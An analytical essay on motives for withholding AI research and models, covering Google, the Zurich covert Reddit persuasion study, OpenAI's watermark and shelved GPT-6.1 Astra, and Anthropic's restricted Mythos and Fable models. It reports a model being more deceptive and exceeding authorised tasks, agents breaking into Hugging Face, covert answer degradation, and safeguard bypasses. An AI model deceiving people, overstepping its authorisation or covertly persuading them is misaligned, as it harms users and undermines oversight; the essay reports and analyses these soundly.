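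Google, as an established company, made a very similar calculation. According to Gizmodo, a chatbot that spread hateful misinformation might lead people to trust Google's search results less. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and safety, so reputation was not his only reason. But reputation was the reason that distinguished Google from OpenAI, because a false answer misleads users just as badly whichever company supplies it.

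Google's executives put the matter differently in public. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reports that James Manyika, the senior vice-president for technology and society, told a conference that such systems carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Manyika and Dean could both have been sincere, but anyone who heard only Manyika would have had no reason to think that Google's caution depended on its size.

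Google later became more willing to accept mistakes. Liz Reid, its head of search, told staff that the company would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. Competition from ChatGPT may have made waiting more harmful to Google than occasional wrong answers, but the models had also improved, so this explanation is unproven. The explanation for the earlier delay is better supported because it came from the executives themselves.

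### The Zurich experiment

Academics can face this kind of blame too. In 2025, after a public outcry, researchers linked to the University of Zurich decided not to publish a study of how well AI could change the minds of people who did not know they were arguing with a machine.

Between November 2024 and March 2025 the researchers ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. For each post the researchers' software generated 16 replies, had another model choose the best in a knockout tournament, and published the winner after a random delay. One researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

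The software assigned posts at random to three versions of the system. These were the results in the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

| Who wrote the comment | What the writer had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | The post, and guesses about its author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
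| Generic AI | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on the forum's style | The post, and training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | Whatever they knew | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments did three to six times as well as human ones. Personalisation, which required a model to go through each person's posting history, added only about one percentage point, far too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because they left out posts that someone later deleted. If people who had lost an argument deleted their posts more or less often than others did, the true rates could be quite different.

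The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers posted them anyway. Their accounts posed as a trauma counsellor and as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. In their prompt to the profiling model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had consented.

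The forum's moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university later distanced itself from the project, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, once it was over. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the researchers refused. The ethics committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but the university took the researchers' side on publication, writing that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the study would be out of proportion to the importance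 of its findings.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the study. Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands, and one of the researchers wrote to a colleague that the group was receiving dozens of death threats. Within days the university said the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish.

The researchers and the university had known about the deception and the broken rules for weeks before the public found out at the end of April. This timing makes it unlikely that the ethical objection alone led to the decision to withhold the research, but it doesn't show that the researchers were mainly protecting their reputations. They may have feared legal action from Reddit or worried about their families. They may also have been moved by the users' anger, and they later offered a "full and deeply felt apology".

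### For and against withholding the study

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the moderators argued that publication would encourage other researchers to treat online communities the same way. They thought researchers needed a disincentive, and that losing the publication was a reasonable one. This reason is based on preventing harm to people whom later researchers might deceive.

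Medicine has a similar rule. *The publication of ethically uncertain research* quotes the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki, a set of principles for medical research on people, under which journals were not to accept reports of experiments that violated them. *A stamp of approval is not a seal of ethics*, an editorial on clinical trials, argues that publication legitimises unethical practice and may reward it.

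Deterrence is a strong argument for withholding results in a profession where careers depend on publications, but the marginal-harm test applies to it too. By the time the researchers gave up their paper, any academic thinking of copying them had already seen the formal warning, the legal threats and the headlines. Withholding the results would have prevented further harm only if it deterred someone whom these had not, and nobody has measured how many such people there are.

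Critics also doubted the study's quality. The moderators thought it showed nothing new and pointed out that the researchers had mixed several models. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, called its scientific quality "more than dubious". If the study is weak, withholding it does less harm, but other scientists need the data and full methods to find out how weak it is.

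Withholding the study did nothing for the people in it, who had already been deceived. Some scholars discussed in *The publication of ethically uncertain research* also argue that refusing to publish unethical work makes it look as if such work doesn't happen. Some medical journals have printed ethically suspect studies alongside a critical editorial.

The main finding became public anyway. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy of the draft, so the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people can spread even though nobody outside the group can check it. After removing details that identified users, the researchers could have released the data without a journal article. This would not have given them a publication, but it would have let other people test the claim.

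### What the missing study could have added

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, which saved part of the evidence. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and checked samples of the results by hand. About two-thirds of the comments claimed or referred to a social identity, three-quarters cited outside sources, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction. But the archive doesn't show which of the three versions of the system produced each comment, so researchers can't use it to check whether personalisation made a difference.

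By comparison, researchers were able to correct a study they had published in *Science* on using chatbots to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. After discrepancies came to light between the article and its analysis, they gave the journal their raw data and a new analysis with similar results, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

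The Zurich researchers argued that their subjects had to be unaware of the AI, because people facing a real propagandist would be unaware of it too. Later work shows that such subjects can still consent to being in a study. In the experiments behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part but were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

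Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use an AI assistant they had built. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one open argument with a chatbot moved another group's views by 0.36. Part of the reason was that 40% of the people with the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant.

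These results may help explain the Zurich figures. People on r/ChangeMyView had asked for arguments against their views, so the AI accounts never had to bring up the subject themselves. A high success rate there is weak evidence that AI could persuade people who haven't asked anyone to change their minds.

But no participant in these later experiments was posting on a public forum where AI and human comments competed for attention. The Zurich data might also have shown how easily a platform can spot such accounts. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns about AI, yet by the time the moderators went public, Reddit had already removed all but 13 of the accounts for breaking its terms of service. A record of what gave those accounts away would have been useful to other platforms.

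### Fear of blame as a safeguard

Fear of blame arguably does some good, though it can sound like a selfish reason to withhold research. A developer whose product hurts strangers doesn't automatically pay for the damage. If the damage brings bad publicity and drives customers away, even a purely self-interested developer has a reason to prevent it.

This works when the loss from blame is about as large as the harm. The table uses the same gain of 50 and 0.3 chance of failure as before. The last column subtracts the expected harm to other people, rather than the developer's expected loss, from the gain.

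| Situation | Harm to others if it fails | Developer's loss if it fails | Result for the developer | Result counting harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame matches harm | 200 | 200 | −10 | −10 |
| Few people trace the harm | 200 | 50 | +35 | −10 |
| A start-up has little to lose | 200 | 20 | +44 | −10 |
| An established company looks ridiculous | 10 | 400 | −70 | +47 |

When a developer is blamed in proportion to the harm it causes, it withholds a product that would do more harm than good. It releases the same product if few people can trace the harm or if it has little to lose. An established company that fears ridicule withholds even a product worth having.

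Two cases suggest that blame can improve behaviour. After the Zurich affair, the university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Pineau said that Meta had learned from Galactica to publish a guide to responsible use with its models. In both cases the public knew whom to blame, and the institution expected to last long enough for its reputation to matter.

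Blame often falls on the wrong people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) condemned the Zurich experiment, but also warned that companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict outside research. Scholars who had always asked for consent could lose access to data as a result. The Zurich researchers would not suffer that loss themselves, so fear for their own reputations gave them too little reason to avoid causing it. The death threats against them were out of all proportion to anything they had done.

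Fear of blame also gives developers a reason to hide their failures. The releaser's calculation depends on the chance of a publicised failure, which a developer can lower either by making the product safer or by letting fewer people find out. Suppose the established company could spend $30 million on safeguards that halve the chance, from 0.3 to 0.15. Its expected result would improve from −70 to −40, which is still a loss. If it could instead spend $1 million on keeping complaints and test results private, and this cut the chance of publicity to 0.1, its expected result would be +9, and it would release the chatbot with all its faults.

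Concealment becomes less attractive if outsiders are likely to discover it and punish it heavily. In the example, more than $9 million in additional expected penalties would be enough to make the company withhold the chatbot. Without that risk, a developer that fears blame has as good a reason to keep quiet about a test the model failed as to be careful about releasing a dangerous model.

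## Telling motives apart when safety, cost and publicity coincide

Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold research, such as keeping a method from rivals. Selling access instead of publishing the weights protects them only partly, because a rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Some models also need so much computing power that the developer wouldn't have enough chips to offer them to everyone.

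A company can also advertise a model by calling it too dangerous to release, as many researchers suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. Publicity is a less obvious motive for withholding a model because companies normally get attention by launching products. A company gets this publicity only if it announces the decision, whereas it would save chips and keep its methods from rivals even if it said nothing.

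These motives often coincide with a concern about harm, because the most capable models tend to be both the most dangerous and the most expensive to run. Suppose a company values withholding a model at $10 million for the harm this prevents, $6 million for the chips it saves and $3 million for the publicity, or $19 million in total. If it would lose $5 million in sales, the company withholds the model, and preventing the harm or saving the chips would each be reason enough. If it would lose $15 million in sales, it still withholds the model, but would release it if either the danger or the chip shortage disappeared.

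A motive for withholding the model is decisive if the company would have released the model without it. When $5 million of sales is at stake, none of the motives is decisive, so there is no "real" one to argue about. When $15 million is at stake, harm and chips are both decisive, but publicity isn't.

### Mixed reasons at OpenAI

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to fellow co-founder Elon Musk that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever was responding to an article warning that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group build an unsafe system. He thought it "totally OK to not share the science" if everyone benefited from the results, but he favoured sharing everything for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

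The exchange is useful evidence because neither man was writing for the public. It shows that OpenAI's leaders had a safety argument for secrecy three years before GPT-2, so they did not invent it later as an excuse. It also shows that their openness was partly self-interested. But OpenAI selected the emails it published in March 2024, while it was defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. The omissions fit his account, because the model's size and the computing power behind it would tell a rival laboratory a lot but would be of no use to a subscriber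 using GPT-4 for fraud.

In the third case, OpenAI withheld a safety tool. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had debated for about two years whether to release a watermark for ChatGPT's output that was 99.9% effective given enough text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. A watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices, leaving a statistical pattern that anyone with the key can find. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on the problem at OpenAI, described a version that doesn't reduce the quality of the writing because, to the reader, every token keeps its original probability.

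OpenAI said that people could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Both concerns are reasonable, and the second is about harm. But OpenAI had also surveyed its users, and according to the Journal almost 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product didn't.

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, so the technical and ethical objections didn't stop every large developer. Anthropic followed in August 2026 because of new European rules, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports. A rule that covers every company removes much of the commercial objection, since customers who dislike watermarks have fewer alternatives. If OpenAI's main concern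 had been second-language writers, such a rule would have made no difference to that concern.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at cybersecurity. In tests, Mythos Preview could find previously unreported flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, then write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) without human help. These abilities could help defenders repair software, but they could also help attackers.

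Anthropic's security researchers worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits. The model could turn separate flaws into working tools and combine those tools into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as one of the primary motivations for the restricted release.

Anthropic instead gave the model to a group of organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. This programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and another in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had missed five million times.

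According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks covered by the policy, such as help with biological weapons, remained low. The decision was therefore a matter of judgement, which makes it harder for outsiders to check. But a company that wanted an excuse could easily have said that its rules required the restriction.

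Anthropic also said in April that it eventually wanted all its users to have models of this class, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable model. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the statement at the time, found the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

### The chip shortage and the hype

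Others doubted the stated reason from the first day. The newsletter BEP Research argued that Anthropic restricted the release mainly because of hardware constraints, and called the pricing page the most important document the company had published. According to AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’*, the Guardian reported that sceptics thought the announcement was hype to attract investment. The same report noted that the US treasury secretary had summoned the heads of major banks to discuss the model. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* argued that a shortage of computing power may have slowed Anthropic down, but that safety determined the final decision.

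The hardware explanation is plausible. Anthropic released a model of this class to the public in June at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and still rationed it. Subscribers could use it at no extra cost for only two weeks, and Anthropic said it would restore the model to their plans when it had enough capacity. If Anthropic was short of chips in June, it could hardly have served a more expensive model to everyone in April.

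If a company were only short of chips, we would expect it to sell its capacity to whoever pays most. Anthropic let its partners use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. A shortage can explain why there were few users, but not why Anthropic restricted what they could do or subsidised them. The partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, whose goodwill is valuable, so Anthropic also had something to gain from the subsidy.

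### What independent testers found

The hype explanation would be strongest if Mythos Preview were an ordinary model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute first gave the model "capture the flag" challenges, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model completed 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

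They also tested Mythos Preview in a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and, by their estimate, would take a human expert 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version tested in May finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

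The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended targets.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equal relied on results for an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close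 to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI pointed out that the money behind Project Glasswing could explain this, since older models might have found the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

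Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that wide availability would probably have forced everyone to fix software much faster. This supports Anthropic's stated reason, especially since the improvement was clearest in exploits, which had concerned Cheng and colleagues most.

The marginal harm is less certain, because attackers would soon have had strong tools whatever Anthropic did. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute had estimated in February that cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace. A few months' head start is still valuable if defenders use it to repair software that attackers would otherwise have broken into.

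### How Mythos and Fable are related

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model. But Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with identical weights and different safeguards.

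| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Weights | An earlier model | The new model | The same as Mythos 5 |
| Who could use it at launch | Glasswing partners and a few others | Existing users of Mythos Preview | Anyone |
| Requests about hacking | Allowed for defensive work | Allowed for defensive work | A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead |

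Fable 5's safeguards depend on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When they detect one, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. They didn't find one, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

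Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, which would mean that the bypass had added almost no harm. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

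Stratechery's business analysis *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious rollout was justified, but treats the bypass as a sign of how little a public release can rely on safeguards.

### Fable's hidden limits

Anthropic had also restricted the use of Fable 5 for building advanced AI, and at first it hid this restriction from the people affected. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording from the 319-page system card. If someone asked for help with, say, the systems used to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less usefully. Anthropic could do this by rewriting the request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or making small changes to its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

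*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a furious reaction to the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible, so users now know that Opus 4.8 is answering these requests.

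Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the restriction also protected its business. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic might have had a mixture of safety and commercial motives, and that either was legitimate.

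The design of the restriction doesn't show what motivated it. The classifiers respond to what a person asks, not to how careful that person's laboratory is, so they also block a rival with excellent safeguards. This is what one would expect from a commercial motive, but a company worried only about harm might have built the same thing, because a classifier can't easily tell a careful laboratory from a careless one.

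The secrecy fits both motives too, because people who notice a refusal can rephrase the request. It would also have made evidence about the model less reliable. The ability to speed up AI development is one of those that safety researchers most want to measure, and an outside researcher who tested Fable 5 for it might have recorded a falsely low score and had no way of knowing.

### From publicity to motive

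The charge that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for publicity is easier to assess as a series of premises:

1. Anthropic gained publicity by calling the model too dangerous to release.
2. Anthropic expected this.
3. Anthropic wanted the publicity.
4. If a company expects and wants a result of its decision, it made the decision in order to get that result.
5. So Anthropic withheld the model for publicity.

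The first premise is true, but only the extra attention from withholding counts, and nobody has measured it. An ordinary launch of the world's best hacking model would also have made headlines, as Fable 5's launch did. The second premise is almost certainly true, because people in the industry remember the reaction to GPT-2. The third is likely. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public shortly before it released Fable 5, and a company preparing to sell shares wants investors to think well of its technology. Anthropic may not have wanted all the attention, though, since a model with a reputation for danger also interests governments.

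The fourth premise is false. A dentist who pulls a rotten tooth wants to be paid, but the tooth still had to come out. If the premise were true, no company could sincerely announce a safety measure that made it look good. The argument instead needs the premise that Anthropic would have released the model if withholding it had brought no publicity, and the headlines are not evidence for that.

A desire for publicity could more easily have influenced how Anthropic made the announcement. The company could have used less dramatic language or left out the list of famous partners. It could hardly have kept the matter secret, because the partners' engineers needed to know why they were repairing so much software, and companies outside the project needed a warning.

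### A Bayesian test

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much an observation should change an opinion about motives. Each motive starts with a probability, which is multiplied by the probability of seeing the observation if that motive was decisive. The results are then divided by their total so that they add up to 100%. An observation that is about equally likely under every motive leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, however striking it is.

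Suppose a company withholds a model that is good at hacking. An outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that the decisive motive was concern about harm, a 40% chance that it was a shortage of chips, and a 20% chance that it was publicity. The outsider then learns four things. The middle columns of the table give the probability of each observation under each motive, and the last column gives the outsider's updated opinion.

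| Observation | Harm | Chips | Publicity | Opinion afterwards (harm / chips / publicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company calls the model dangerous | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 41% / 36% / 23% |
| Newspapers cover the decision widely | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 40% / 35% / 25% |
| Outside testers confirm the danger | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 59% / 29% / 12% |
| The company doubles its supply of chips and still withholds the model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 86% / 5% / 9% |

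In the first row, harm gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, chips get 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and publicity gets 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20. The total is 0.88, and harm makes up 41% of it.

The announcement and the headlines barely change the outsider's estimates, though they take up most of the public argument in such cases. The extra chips make the biggest difference because they remove one incentive and leave the others in place. If the company had instead released the model as soon as the chips arrived, without any new safeguards, the outsider should have drawn the opposite conclusion. If that observation had probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.3 under the harm, chips and publicity explanations, the last row would be 11%, 75% and 14%.

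The starting opinion matters less than one might expect. A sceptic who began with 10% for harm, 60% for chips and 30% for publicity would reach 50% for harm by the end of the original table.

The calculation assumes that exactly one motive was decisive, although sometimes several motives are, or none. It also treats the observations as independent evidence. If the newspapers only repeated what the company told them, counting both the announcement and the coverage counts the same evidence twice.

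### Applying the test to Mythos

For Mythos Preview, the independent tests are weaker evidence about motives than the outside confirmation in the table. A model that strains a company's supply of chips is probably very capable, and so probably good at hacking too. The tests show that Anthropic had good reason to worry about harm, and they make the publicity explanation less likely. They help much less in determining whether Anthropic was motivated by concern about harm or by a limited supply of chips.

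The timing of the June release doesn't separate these motives well either. The new safeguards and the cheaper model arrived on the same day, as we would expect whether Anthropic was waiting for safeguards or for lower costs. Releasing the cheaper model without the safeguards, or Mythos Preview with the safeguards at its old price, would have been far more informative.

The restriction to cybersecurity work is better evidence of concern about harm, because a company that was merely short of chips had little reason to impose it. The money and effort Anthropic put into safeguards are also better evidence. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, and it accepted that the classifiers would annoy paying customers. Reputation could explain some of this, since a company that called its model dangerous in April can't casually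 release it to everyone in June. But Anthropic also announced its condition for release in advance and then met it, which is one sign of a decision based on harm.

Concern about harm was therefore probably a decisive motive for restricting Mythos Preview. Limited hardware may also have been decisive, because Anthropic might have been unable to sell the model widely in April even if it had been harmless. There is little evidence that Anthropic would have released it widely if restricting it had brought no publicity.

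### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, confirmed this. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

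Publicity is a weaker explanation here than it was for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described its model as too good at something, whereas OpenAI's model deceived people and exceeded its instructions, which is bad publicity. Investors also dislike it when a company cancels a product a few weeks before launch.

The other motives are much harder to separate, because concerns about harm, product quality and reputation would all have led OpenAI to shelve the model. Businesses won't pay for an assistant that lies to them or enters other people's systems without permission, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it even if it cared nothing for anyone else's safety. It also had a reputation to protect. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a second incident with a model that had already failed its tests would have been very hard to excuse.

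The cost of the decision would normally help reveal the motive, since a company that gives up a lot of money for a stated reason probably means it. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving GPT-6.1 may have lost it only a few weeks of sales. If engineers already expected the successor to be ready soon, the decision was cheap.

GPT-6.2's scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would be more revealing. If GPT-6.2 did no better and OpenAI released it anyway, the alignment results were probably not decisive in September. It would also help to know whether OpenAI's own staff kept using GPT-6.1 after the company shelved it. A model that exceeds its instructions can do damage from inside the company, so a developer worried about harm would restrict internal use as well, while one worried only about customers would see no need to.

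### Keeping the strongest models inside

The debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over internal-only models raises the same question about whole generations of models. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some employees wanted to stop training new ones. One researcher said models smarter than their developers would be able to "trick us successfully".

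Keeping a model for internal use would serve nearly every motive at once. It would keep the model away from criminals, prevent distillation, save the chips that customers would have used, and give the company's own researchers a tool that no rival can buy. The company could still earn money by selling what the model produces. Mills mentions a version of this in which outsiders get access through products for businesses, science and mathematics. Howard's complaint about Fable 5 would apply more strongly, because outsiders would not have even a weakened version.

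Commercial pressure also pushes companies to release models. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety by releasing the models, and a company that could sell access to its best model gives up a great deal of revenue by withholding it. So we shouldn't assume that a company is keeping a model internal for the money, at least until it has found a way to profit from using the model internally.

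A company that withholds a model to prevent harm can be expected to treat internal use differently depending on the harm. Keeping the model internal removes most of the risk that customers will misuse it, but little of the risk that it will deceive its developers or break out of its test environment, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A company that cites the second kind of risk but keeps using the model freely for its own research is acting as though it had another decisive reason for withholding it.

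Restrictions that also slow a company's own work are the most informative about its motives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Such a delay loses the company time against its rivals and withholds no product that they could have copied, so a commercial motive explains it poorly. But Anthropic had an interest in mentioning the delay, and an outsider would need to know how long it lasted and whether the chips were ready before training began to give it much weight.

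## How companies control publication of unfavourable findings

Outsiders noticed when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but they are much less likely to notice when a company holds back a finding about a model already on sale. Most of the evidence about such decisions comes from researchers who resigned, lost their jobs or spoke anonymously to newspapers, and the companies often dispute their accounts.

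Companies have good reasons to review papers before publication, but the review also lets managers block or soften findings that make the company look bad. Companies have other ways to do this too.

| Method of control | When it takes effect | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Topic screening | Before the research begins | Nothing, unless someone leaks the rules |
| Edits to tone | Before publication | A paper with no trace of the changes |
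| Embargo | After the researchers finish | A paper that appears late |
| Refusal | After the researchers finish | Nothing, unless an author objects in public |
| Reassignment of a team | At any time | A new line on the organisation chart |
| Contracts that forbid criticism | During employment and often for life | Fewer critics |
| Self-censorship | Before anyone proposes the research | Nothing |

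### Screening and softening at Google

In 2020 Google introduced a review for "sensitive topics", according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. The company asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that guesses people's feelings or opinions) and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters relied on internal webpages and other communications, and on interviews with researchers, so the review's existence is better documented than most of what follows.

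Some of these subjects are dangerous. For example, a government could use face analysis to track dissidents. A lawyer might also spot an illegal use of personal data. But public relations staff have no special knowledge of whether a study will hurt anyone, so Google presumably included them because it was also worried about how the research would look.

In at least three cases, Google also asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. One of the papers was about content recommendation, which chooses what people see next on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to take great care to "strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges.

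In February 2021, Reuters reported that Google researcher Nicholas Carlini had complained to colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. The lawyers had edited a paper he worked on about language models leaking their training data. By his account, they changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They also removed references to Google's technology and a finding that a model had leaked copyrighted text. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone and said the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately.

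Google's explanation is plausible for a word like "breach", which has a specific legal meaning and which Carlini said the lawyers had also removed. It is less plausible for "concerns". A reviewer who only wanted accuracy would sometimes make a paper sound worse for the company, but all the changes Carlini described made it sound better. Deleting the finding about copyrighted text also removed a fact that readers could not have worked out from the rest of the paper. However, Carlini's email is the only public record of these edits, and he may have listed only the ones that annoyed him.

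### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The best-known dispute over a Google paper came to a head in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written the paper with colleagues at Google and researchers at the University of Washington, including the linguist Emily Bender. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models used a lot of energy and absorbed prejudices from collections of text too big for anyone to inspect. It also warned that people would read meaning into fluent text that a model had assembled without understanding it. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

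Fortune (2021) reports that Google executives demanded that Gebru retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru asked Google to explain the decision and name the people behind it, and said that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied by email that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who later cited reputational risk as a reason for caution with LaMDA, defended the decision in an email to staff. He said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, replied on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

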